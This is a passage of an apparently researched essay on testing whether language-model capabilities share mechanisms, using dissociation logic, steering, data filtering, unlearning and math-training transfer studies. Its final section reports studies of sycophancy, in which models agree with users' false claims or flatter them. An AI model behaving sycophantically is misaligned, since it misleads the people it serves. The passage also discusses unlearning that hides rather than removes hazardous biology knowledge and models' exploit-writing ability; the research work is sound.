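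Whether a gap between two scores is unusual depends on how closely the scores normally move together. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) compared several definitions of dissociation in patients at a hospital in Rome, using pairs of tests with correlations between 0.21 and 0.84. Definitions that ignored the correlation could miss many dissociated patients, especially on closely correlated tests. For a language model, a researcher can estimate the normal variation by repeating the control several times with different random choices.

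### Why the effects can run one way

With more capabilities, the results form a table with a row for each intervention and a column for each measure. It looks like a correlation matrix, but a correlation matrix is always symmetric, and this table need not be. The usual reason is that one skill is a prerequisite of the other. Physics problems require arithmetic, for example, but arithmetic does not require physics. An invented table of spillovers might look like this:

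| Capability removed | Arithmetic | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.8 |
| Physics | 0 | 1 |

An evaluator who ran only the experiment in the bottom row would conclude that the two capabilities are separate. Training a capability can also give different results from removing it. For example, if a model already calculates well enough for physics, more arithmetic training won't improve its physics performance, even though losing arithmetic would ruin it.

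*Double Dissociation*, by Davies, recounts a case from neuropsychology, the study of how brain damage affects mental abilities. In the 1960s, most neuropsychologists thought that new information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, which made short-term memory a prerequisite. A patient known as HM fitted this theory, since after surgery he could still repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. Then Warrington and Shallice described a patient, KF, who could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. If short-term memory were a prerequisite, KF's long-term memory should have failed too. Psychologists therefore moved towards theories with a separate route into long-term memory.

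### When one test is just more fragile

HM's case alone could not have settled the matter, and neither can disabling the coding weights in the invented example, because the coding test may be easier to disrupt than the other test. *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure* (Shallice, 1991) lists differences in the resources that tasks require among the artefacts that can mislead researchers. Davies quotes Shallice's example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This doesn't show that there are two reading systems, because rare words are harder to read.

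The capability formula from the first section, $P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose coding and biology depend on exactly the same ability $\theta$, and both tests have slope $a = 2$. The coding test has difficulty $b = 2$ and the biology test has difficulty $b = -1$.

| Shared ability $\theta$ | Coding | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (undamaged) | 88% | 100% |
| 1 (moderate damage) | 12% | 98% |
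| −1 (severe damage) | 0% | 50% |

Two tests that rely on the same ability can appear to dissociate if one is much easier than the other. In this example, moderate damage lowers the coding score by 76 points but the biology score by only 2, because the biology test requires much less ability than the model has. Severe damage leaves the model with too little ability for the biology test as well, and that score halves. A researcher can therefore check a single dissociation by increasing the damage or by using a harder biology test.

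A test can have this problem even when the starting score is well below 100%. A model might score 75% in biology because nearly three-quarters of the questions are trivial for it and the rest are far too hard. Moderate damage to the model will hardly change that score either.

### What a double dissociation can establish

In a double dissociation, one intervention impairs $A$ and spares $B$, and another does the reverse. The invented example is one, so a difference in fragility can't explain it. If coding were the more fragile test, the damage that cut biology from 75 to 30 should have lowered coding even more, but coding fell by only one point.

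Researchers have to be careful about which scores they compare, though. Bates and colleagues describe two imaginary patients, one who has lost 25% of a shared resource and one who has lost 70%. On one task, performance falls in proportion to the loss. On another, it stays near its maximum until about 30% of the resource is gone, and then drops steeply. The mildly injured patient does better on the steep task than on the proportional one, and the severely injured patient shows the reverse. This looks like a double dissociation, yet the patients differ only in how much of the one resource they have left.

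Davies's solution, taken from Shallice, is to compare the two patients on each task rather than the two tasks within each patient. Here the mildly injured patient does better on both tasks, so one resource is enough to explain the results. In the coding and biology example, the copy with disabled biology weights scores higher at coding (79 to 40), and the copy with disabled coding weights scores higher at biology (73 to 30). No single resource can produce this pattern if having more of it never lowers a score.

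That last condition matters. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argue that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations. For example, a process might work like a dial that improves coding and harms biology when someone turns it up. In the unchanged model the dial sits in the middle, where both scores are good. One intervention turns it down and ruins coding, while the other turns it up and ruins biology. (The small drops of 2 points and 1 point don't fit the dial, but they may be noise.)

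Dunn and Kirsner therefore propose stricter evidence, a "reversed association", in which two scores move in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair. Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, explains why a single process can't produce this pattern. If each score only rises, or only falls, as the process gets stronger, the two scores either always move in the same direction or always move in opposite directions.

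The researcher can look for a reversed association by disabling both sets of weights in one copy. If this copy scores about 40 in coding and 30 in biology, both scores are lower than in the unchanged model, whereas between the two singly damaged copies one score rises as the other falls. No setting of a dial could lower both scores, so the dial explanation fails.

Kadlec and van Rooij point out in *Beyond Existence* that the extra copy is unnecessary if one assumes that a stronger process never lowers either score. This assumption is usually safe for capabilities but riskier for propensities, since a stronger tendency to refuse will improve a model's score on harmful requests and worsen it on harmless ones.

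Kadlec and van Rooij also correct Dunn and Kirsner by showing that a reversed association rules out a single process, but that the two processes need not be independent. Suppose one test score is $p$ and the other is $p + q$, where $q$ is a second process and $q = -p^2$. As $p$ increases from 0, the first score keeps rising, while the second rises until $p = 0.5$ and then falls. The two scores therefore show a reversed association even though $p$ fully determines $q$.

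A double dissociation also doesn't imply that two capabilities have little in common. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person who is allergic to prawns and another who is allergic to peanuts. Each can eat what makes the other ill, yet the same digestive system processes both foods, apart from some small chemical differences. Coding and biology could likewise share nearly all their machinery and still dissociate perfectly when someone damages the few parts they don't share. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* similarly reports that, when a simple electrical system is systematically damaged, double dissociations typically would not reveal its modules.

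Chater adds that tasks may differ only in what can substitute for a damaged part. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left hand but can't use it to write on a blackboard. Someone with injured legs can write sitting down but can't pick fruit. The two tasks dissociate even though both normally use the legs and the right hand.

Davies accepts such counterexamples but still defends the method. In his view, a double dissociation makes separate components more likely without proving them, like other scientific evidence. The inference is somewhat safer with language models than with patients. Shallice also warns that a dissociation between patients may be an artefact of differences that existed before their injuries, or of reorganisation of the brain afterwards. Two copies of a model start out identical, and their weights don't change after the intervention unless someone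 trains them again.

The limited conclusion is often enough for an evaluator. A double dissociation shows that a developer can damage either capability and leave the other nearly intact, so a low biology score after such a change is not evidence of a low coding score. This holds even if the two capabilities share 99% of their mechanism.

### General damage and the size of the change

Damage to the whole model causes the opposite mistake. If an intervention makes the text incoherent, coding and biology scores will both fall, and the researcher may wrongly attribute this to a shared mechanism. In Srivastav's experiments, steering at Qwen's last layer turned almost all of the output Chinese at every strength, but the text tended to collapse into repetition, which someone counting only Chinese characters would have recorded as a success. In the late layers of the Llama model, random vectors also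 partly shifted the output language, so the full effect of steering there overstates what the language direction contributes.

Even mild disruption can distort a score. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) asked the model Gemma 3 4B to answer with exactly two whole numbers. At one steering strength, 222 of the 648 answers broke this format. On a coding or biology test, counting such answers as wrong could make a formatting problem look like a lost capability. It helps to add measures of fluency, format and some unrelated skill to every table of interventions, because a targeted change should not affect them.

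Spillover also depends on how much the researcher damages or trains the model. In the earlier example with one shared ability, the spillover in raw points is 0.02 after moderate damage and 0.57 after severe damage. With training, even the sign could change. A short course of training on code might mainly teach the answer format, which would raise the biology score as well. Longer training would improve coding itself, and very long training might overwrite some of the model's knowledge of biology. The same experiment could then give positive, zero or negative spillover depending on when the researcher stopped. A single value therefore doesn't describe the relationship between two capabilities, and researchers should measure spillover at several amounts of training, each with its own control.

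### Reading, steering and use

In activation experiments, researchers can often read information from a model's activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained for the purpose. They can sometimes change the model's behaviour by steering along the same direction. Neither result establishes that the model normally uses that direction to produce the behaviour, and several papers from 2026 show how widely probing results, steering results and the model's normal use of a direction can diverge.

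Walsh and Barkett found information in Gemma that they could read but not use to control its bets. People tend to take more risk after a loss that exists only on paper than after one they have settled. The researchers built a direction from 756 pairs of prompts about paper and settled outcomes, and it also separated the two kinds of outcome in new prompts. They then steered Gemma both ways along this direction and asked it for a bet. The median change was zero at every steering strength. The average bet rose slightly in both cases, by 12 Swiss francs one way and 7 the other at equal strength.

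Their data also show, on a small scale, the problem with correlations across models. Across all prompts, bets were 84 francs higher when activations were one standard deviation further along the direction. After the researchers controlled for features such as the subject of the prompt and the amount of money, the difference shrank to 5 francs and was no longer significant. Within matched pairs, the correlation was only 0.07. However, the researchers edited only one layer at one position in the text, so Gemma may use the information elsewhere.

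The choice of layer can make a large difference to steering. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, which studied emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that handles text, sound and images. Their probes worked best at the last of its 28 layers, but steering towards joy at that layer raised a joy score by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as a random vector. Steering at four earlier layers together raised it by 0.55. Wang and colleagues describe this as a 26-fold gap, but it compares one layer with four. The one earlier layer they report separately raised the score by 0.15, about seven times the effect at the last layer, and its 95% interval just includes zero. It still makes sense that the last layer is a poor place to steer, since no later layers remain to act on the change.

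Successful steering can be misleading too. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) examined a feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to names the model doesn't know. Other researchers had found the feature with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features, and had shown that steering with it makes the model decline to answer. Che and Li confirmed this on 400 questions about unfamiliar people, films, songs and cities. Steering raised the share the model declined from 33% to 79%.

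But this kind of steering sets the feature far outside its range on ordinary text. When Che and Li set it to a high value within that range, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.2. At the same position in the text, a value beyond the range raised the share by 12 points. Such extreme values may trigger later computations that ordinary variation in the feature never does.

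They therefore propose three tests that use only natural values. For example, one question might ask about a name the model knows, and a similar question about a name it doesn't.

- **Installation:** copy the feature's value from the unknown name into the run with the known name, and see how much of the normal difference in behaviour appears.
- **Removal:** copy the value in the other direction, and see how much of the difference disappears.
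- **Rescue:** disturb an earlier part of the model so that the behaviour changes, then restore only the feature, and see how much of the behaviour returns.

Installation tests whether the feature is enough to produce the behaviour, while removal and rescue test whether the model uses it. Che and Li also applied these tests to directions fitted to the difference between known and unknown names, and to a set of 147 features for matching verbs to singular and plural subjects. A value of 1 means the full effect.

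| What the researchers edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar features, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not run |
| Known-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not run |

The grammar features pass all three tests, so the tests can detect a mechanism when there is one. Rescue still depends on the editing method, falling from 0.88 to 0.56 when the same values were written into the model in a different way. For the two single features in Gemma, none of the four effects is statistically distinguishable from zero.

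The Llama result is the most difficult for anyone looking for dissociations. Installing the direction's value reproduces nearly all of the behaviour, but removing the direction changes almost nothing. Other parts of the model may carry the same information and compensate. Srivastav's results show the same pattern. Removing the language direction from Qwen's early or middle layers left the share of Chinese characters at 89%, while removing it from the last layer cut the share to 18%.

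If steering along one direction worsens both coding and biology scores, the two capabilities may share a mechanism, or the steering may have been strong enough to disrupt two separate ones. Keeping activations within the range the model normally produces helps distinguish these explanations. If removing the direction under the same constraint also lowers both scores, and unrelated measures hold steady, the evidence for a shared mechanism is much stronger.

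If neither score falls, or only one does, other parts of the model may have compensated for the removal, so the researcher should repeat it throughout the model. Che and Li did this with a direction that controls whether a model refuses to follow instructions. Removing the direction at one layer and one position lowered the refusal rate by 5 percentage points, while removing it at every layer and position lowered the rate by 45.

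## Training or removing one capability and measuring others

When researchers remove a language model's knowledge of one subject, its scores in other subjects usually change little. Training a model on one skill has wider effects, but they vary from model to model, and some scores fall. Part of the apparent effect on other skills comes from how models format their answers.

### Leaving hazardous biology out of the training data

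In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of unfiltered text. For the others, they removed documents related to biological threats, then repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same amount.

The filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list. The strong version removed every flagged document, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. The weak version used a small classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the final phase, which reduced the share removed in that phase to 5%.

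The target measure was WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats. A model can score 46% without this knowledge by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions.

| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, remaining questions | 43.6% | 33.9% |
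| MMLU (general knowledge) | 45.7% | 44.7% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.6% | 76.7% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 51.9% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.2% | 55.8% |

Guessing scores 25% on both WMDP-Bio and MMLU. The filter removed about half of the WMDP-Bio score above that level, but only 5% of the MMLU score above it. That 5% may not be spillover to other capabilities, because four of MMLU's 57 subjects are in or close to biology. With 868 questions, the 95% interval for the WMDP-Bio drop is wide, from about 5 to 14 points.

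The WMDP-Bio score is unlikely to have fallen further just because that test is more fragile, since the two tests have the same format and their scores started within about two points of each other. O'Brien and colleagues also trained both models on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions to check whether the filtered model was merely less used to exams. Both models gained roughly two points on WMDP-Bio, and the gap between them remained.

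### Unlearning can hide knowledge without removing it

O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method scrambles a model's activations on harmful text while preserving them on harmless text. The multiple-choice biology score fell slightly further than with filtering, and general scores again changed little. But when the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the circuit-broken model's biology score quickly recovered, so it had kept its knowledge. The filtered models' scores stayed low after the same training, and these models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on text about biological threats.

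The two methods also had different side effects. In another test, the prompt included the abstract of a biology paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well on this test, but the circuit-broken ones did not. The filtered models show that a model can use hazardous biology information in its prompt without having learned much of it in training. Results from circuit breaking alone might have suggested that both abilities depend on one mechanism. The filtered models' result is bad news for developers, because a filtered model with a search tool could look up the missing information.

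Other unlearning methods can do broader damage. O'Brien and colleagues decided against using one called TAR, partly because earlier tests had found that it made models less fluent and harmed capabilities it wasn't aimed at.

### Memory, arithmetic and logic in the weights

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for stopping a language model from reciting memorised text. The method also damaged the model's arithmetic but left its logical reasoning almost intact.

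They split each weight matrix $W$ into simple pieces. A piece responds to one pattern $v_j$ in the incoming activations and adds one pattern $u_i$ to the output:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} (u_i^{\top} W v_j)\, u_i v_j^{\top}$$

Each piece gets a score $\lambda_i \mu_j$, where $\mu_j$ is the strength of the pattern $v_j$ across a large sample of text and $\lambda_i$ is the sensitivity of the model's prediction error to $u_i$. The product estimates curvature, which is how sharply the error rises when the piece changes. Pieces that the model uses for many different texts score high, while a piece it needs only to recite one passage scores low because changing it doesn't affect the error on the rest of the sample.

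In three late layers of the model OLMo-2 7B, Merullo and colleagues kept the highest-scoring pieces that together made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They then compared the edited model with the original:

| Type of task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86% |
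| Finding facts in a supplied passage | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The damage was quite specific to arithmetic. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out every step correctly but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at 26%. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing scores about 10%, and the model lost more than half of its mathematics score above chance.

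Factual recall also behaved as more than one capability. The model's accuracy at naming company chief executives, one of the rarest kinds of fact in the test, fell by 78% relative to the original. Its accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most.

These results are a single dissociation, so arithmetic may just be more fragile than logic, since one wrong digit makes a sum wrong but a logical argument may still hold after a small disturbance. However, Merullo and colleagues found that tasks whose activations relied more on the deleted pieces also lost more performance, which suggests that arithmetic has specialised components.

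*Math Neurosurgery* (2024) describes a more direct attempt to disable mathematics, which finds weights that are important for mathematics problems but not for a comparison dataset and sets them to zero. This nearly eliminated performance on the MATH benchmark and left scores on MMLU and RACE, a reading test, largely unchanged. However, MMLU and RACE were also the comparison datasets, so the method had selected weights that were unimportant for them, and their stable scores aren't surprising. The experiment shows that some weights matter much more for mathematics than for reading, but not how much of the network the two skills share.

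Knowledge can be separated at an even finer level. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) identified groups of features that become active together in Gemma 2 2B, including one for China and another for the idea of a capital city. Before any change, the model gave Beijing as China's capital with a probability of 97%. Switching off the China group made Madrid the most likely answer. Switching off the capital-city group instead lowered the probability of Beijing to about 6%, similar to that of "China" itself.

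The same China group was active for questions about the country's capital and currency. When Deng and colleagues replaced one country's group with another's, the model gave the second country's capital in 98% of cases, its currency in 93% and its language in 96%. Different pieces of knowledge about a country therefore depend on a shared component. Replacing one verb's group with another's worked only 48% of the time.

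### Training on mathematics

Most experiments on training one skill have used mathematics, because a program can check the answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base this way on mathematics alone and reported gains in programming, science and several other fields. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later trained the same model and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same problems, with mixed results.

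| Test (score before → after) | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
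| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented claims) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

The planning result shows how easily a study can overstate transfer. Qwen's planning scores after training agree across the two studies, but its scores before training differ by 44 points. The untrained model could evidently plan fairly well, and Huan and colleagues' test probably failed to detect this, perhaps because the model didn't give its answers in the expected form.

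This one test also dominates their summary statistic, the transferability index. For each test they divide the gain by the starting score, and they average these relative gains within a group of tests. The index is the average for the other group divided by the average for mathematics:

$$\text{TI} = \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}} \times 100$$

Huan and colleagues report an index of about 80 for the four tests of other kinds of reasoning. Planning accounts for 87% of the relative gain in that group because its starting score was so low. Without planning, the index would fall to about 15, which still indicates positive transfer.

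Gemma's mathematics hardly improved, so its results provide little evidence about whether better mathematics helps other skills. But its score for using software tools rose from 43.3 to 52.6, and its score on MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, fell from 76.5 to 68.1. The training must have caused such changes in some way other than by improving its mathematics.

The evidence of transfer to programming and science is stronger for Qwen, since both studies found it. But both compare the trained model with the untrained one, so general practice at answering questions could explain some of the gain. Cheng and colleagues partly controlled for this in a second Qwen run, in which they added 5,000 coding problems to the 48,000 in mathematics and trained for the same number of steps. As expected, the model scored higher on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, than after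 training on mathematics alone (30.2 against 23.6). It also scored higher on two mathematics benchmarks, AIME 2024 (46.2 against 33.1) and OMEGA (25.1 against 17.7). The amount of training can't explain the higher mathematics scores, so coding practice probably helped Qwen with mathematics.

Both studies also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. Huan and colleagues found that this often made models worse at tasks that need little reasoning. Cheng and colleagues found the same and call it catastrophic forgetting. In their Qwen experiment, the AIME 2024 score rose from 14.3 to 63.0, while IFEval fell from 66.2 to 22.0 and HaluEval from 35.8 to zero. HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so a model that had forgotten everything would still get about half of them right by guessing. A score of zero suggests that the model never finished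 its answers or gave them in a form the scoring program rejected, so it may still have had the capability HaluEval tests.

### How practice in one subject can hurt another

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. In their account, reinforcement learning on mathematics makes some strategies more likely, and the model carries this preference over to other subjects. If it executes every strategy perfectly, then after long training its chance of solving a new problem is

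$$P_{\text{after}} = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{strategy is favoured and works})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{strategy is favoured})}$$

Suppose a model tries algebra on 50% of new problems, systematic search on 30%, and recall of a similar problem on 20%. Mathematics training then eliminates recall and leaves the ratio of algebra to search unchanged. The chance of success rises from 30% to 37.5% (0.3/0.8) on a problem that only search can solve, and falls from 20% to zero on one that only recall can solve. A shared mechanism for choosing strategies can therefore produce positive spillover on one task and negative on another.

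There is some evidence that training changes which strategies a model uses. Cheng and colleagues had Qwen attempt 240 questions 16 times each, before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's attempts used a strategy that the original model had not used in its 16 attempts at the same question. Some of these strategies may be new, but the original model might have used them given more attempts.

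Mathematics training made Qwen more reliable at programming problems it could already solve occasionally, without noticeably widening the range it could solve. On CodeContests, the share of problems it solved in one attempt rose from 19.7% to 25.8%, but the share it solved within 1,024 attempts only rose from 63.1% to 63.7%. On BoxNet, a reasoning task on which the original model rarely succeeded, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose more, from 34% to 51%.

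### Coding and cybersecurity

For coding and cybersecurity, the most prominent evidence comes from Anthropic's 2026 releases, which were not controlled experiments. In April, the company gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and the model's security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work.

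Outside evaluators have confirmed that Claude Mythos Preview improved at cyberattacks, but not what caused the improvement. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), calls the model's ability to turn security flaws into working attacks a step-change. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model also reports a striking leap on many other benchmarks. When so many scores rise in one release, the scores alone can't show which part of the training improved which skill. Ordinary programming data also presumably includes a lot of finding and fixing bugs, so a model can learn about security without any training on security tasks.

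Anthropic then tried to separate the two skills. ITPro quotes the company as saying it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber capabilities while training its next model, Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder describes large gains over Opus 4.6 in coding and in reading documents, while the commentator thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, says the model's cyber skill is similar to that of Opus 4.6. If both descriptions are right, coding improved and cyber skill did not, as expected if the selective reduction worked. The missing control is a copy of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction, whose cyber scores might have been no higher.

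Anthropic withheld cyber training from Claude Opus 5, released in July, but the model's cyber performance still rose (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic writes that any such skill "likely reflects general capability gains". The result fits the "deep" world, in which one underlying ability improves many skills, but it also fits a narrower overlap between coding and security.

In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Opus 5 nearly matched the company's stronger cyber model, Mythos 5, at finding security flaws (79.4% of the time, against 80%). But it produced working exploits for 4 challenges, against 13 for Mythos 5. Epoch AI also treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate questions. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic presents the gap as deliberate, because it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks.

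That explanation is plausible, since finding a flaw is close to ordinary debugging and exploiting it is not, but there are others. Perhaps about 80% of the flaws are easy for both models and the rest are too hard for either, which would hide a general difference in ability. The counts are also small. If the two models were equally good at writing exploits, 17 successes would still split at least as unevenly as 13 to 4 about one time in twenty. The released version of Opus 5 also blocks exploit generation, so its score would be too low if those safeguards were active during the test.

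Anthropic could settle much of this with a controlled experiment that gives a smaller model extra training on coding and tests it on both finding and exploiting flaws.

### Comparing the interventions with correlations across models

Earlier studies measured correlations for some of these pairs or similar ones, so we can say roughly which of the four combinations of correlation and mechanism each pair belongs to.

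| Pair | Correlation across models | Effect of intervening | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology and general knowledge | Probably high (0.73 on average among Ilić and Gignac's tests) | Filtering halves the first and barely changes the second | Correlated, largely separate mechanisms |
| Arithmetic and logic | 0.64 on average among Kearns's reasoning tasks | Arithmetic falls, logic holds | Correlated, probably partly separate |
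| Mathematics and programming | 0.90 for GSM8K and HumanEval, without the time trend | Both rise in Qwen, little clear transfer in Gemma | Correlated, probably partly shared in Qwen |
| Mathematics and science | 0.86 for MATH and GPQA Diamond, without the time trend | Both rise in Qwen, science falls slightly in Gemma | Correlated, probably partly shared in Qwen |
| A country's capital and its currency | Presumably near zero, because nearly all models know both | One component changes both answers | Not correlated, shared mechanism |
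| Coding and cybersecurity | Both rose in Mythos Preview | No controlled result | Undetermined |

The biology result is the clearest case of a correlation that no longer holds after an intervention. The filtered model's general knowledge was almost unchanged, whereas a correlation of 0.73 would predict a clear drop. A good general score after filtering is therefore weak evidence of how much hazardous knowledge remains.

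In the capital and currency example, editing a model to forget one fact about a country could easily disturb its other knowledge of that country, even though benchmark scores would not show the connection.

Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same mathematics problems, and the effects on programming differed between them. The high correlation between mathematics and programming therefore doesn't guarantee strong transfer in every model.

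## Separate mechanisms behind sycophancy and refusal

Researchers can intervene on propensities as well as capabilities, and have done so for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal (declining requests). Both words cover several behaviours. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy. The term meant giving in to a user's factual error in 44 of them and praising the user's abilities or work in 12. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, who disagreed about which behaviours count as sycophancy, although 94% called it a significant problem. A single sycophancy score would be easier to justify if these behaviours shared a mechanism.

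### Agreement and praise in one arithmetic problem

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for such a mechanism behind agreement and praise. They distinguish three behaviours, which a subtraction problem can illustrate:

- **Sycophantic agreement:** the user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model also answers 5.
- **Genuine agreement:** the user claims that 18 − 12 = 6, and the model also answers 6.
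- **Sycophantic praise:** the model flatters the user ("You are brilliant"), whether or not it agrees and whether or not the claim is true.

One response can contain both praise and agreement, so the researchers varied the truth of the claim and the presence of praise independently. They used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts, such as which country a city is in. A five-year-old might deserve praise for a subtraction, so the prompts introduced the user as a mathematics professor.

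A model that believes the answer is 5 is mistaken, not sycophantic. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore kept only questions that the model could answer when nobody suggested an answer. The correct answer $y^*$ had to be well ahead of the most probable alternative $y'$:

$$\log p(y^*) - \log p(y') \geq 1$$

This makes the correct answer at least 2.7 times as probable. The model also had to answer correctly in at least 40 of 50 attempts.

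### A direction for each behaviour

For each behaviour, the researchers recorded the model's activations $h$ at the end of many responses. They averaged the activations for responses with the behaviour ($D^+$) and for those without it ($D^-$), and subtracted one average from the other:

$$w = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

The result, $w$, is the difference-in-means direction. They calculated $w$ at every layer and compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

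In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They began to separate at about layer 10, and by layer 25 their similarity was about 0.07. From layer 30 they partly converged again. The cosine similarity between the praise direction and either agreement direction stayed below 0.2 throughout. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

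These cosines don't require two separate agreement mechanisms, however. Suppose the activations contain one signal $a$ for agreeing with the user and another signal $t$, at right angles to it, for giving a true answer. If true and false answers are equally common among agreements and disagreements, the sycophantic direction is proportional to $a - t$ and the genuine one to $a + t$. Their cosine is

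$$\frac{|a|^2 - |t|^2}{|a|^2 + |t|^2}$$

This value is close to 1 in layers where the truth signal is still weak, and is 0 where the two signals are equally strong. The model could therefore have a single agreement mechanism and a separate way of registering whether an answer is true. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

### Steering one behaviour at a time

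To find out whether the directions affect behaviour, the researchers steered each model along one direction at a time, at each layer in turn. The table shows the average change over all layers, in percentage points:

| Model | Behaviour they steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
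| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

In the Qwen models, steering one behaviour left the others nearly unchanged. The results were less clear-cut in Llama, where steering praise changed one of the agreement rates by 7.9 points on average. That is more than steering sycophantic agreement changed sycophantic agreement itself.

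The evidence that praise is separate from agreement is stronger than the evidence that sycophantic and genuine agreement are separate from each other. After the knowledge filter, the unsteered model agreed with practically every true claim and almost no false ones, so genuine agreement had no room to rise and sycophantic agreement had no room to fall. The researchers steered sycophantic agreement only upwards and genuine agreement only downwards. A single mechanism for agreeing with the user would have produced the same results, since strengthening it would add only false agreements and weakening it would remove only true ones. The evidence on praise doesn't have this problem, because sycophantic agreement could have risen when the researchers steered towards praise, and in the Qwen models it hardly did.

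The praise measure is artificial, though. The researchers had the model complete a sentence beginning "you are" and a classifier rate the adjective. The test therefore measures whether steering changes the model's choice of adjective, but not how often the model would flatter a user in an ordinary answer.

The researchers also removed each behaviour's directions from the activations and tested whether the behaviours could still be detected. Removing the praise directions made praise undetectable but did not affect the detection of agreement. Removing the directions for genuine agreement made sycophantic agreement harder to detect in roughly the first ten layers, where the two overlap, but not in later layers.

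These results are compatible with earlier work that steered sycophancy with a single general direction, because such steering can work even if there is more than one mechanism. A direction halfway between two directions at right angles has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so adding it shifts both behaviours.

### Tests on harder questions

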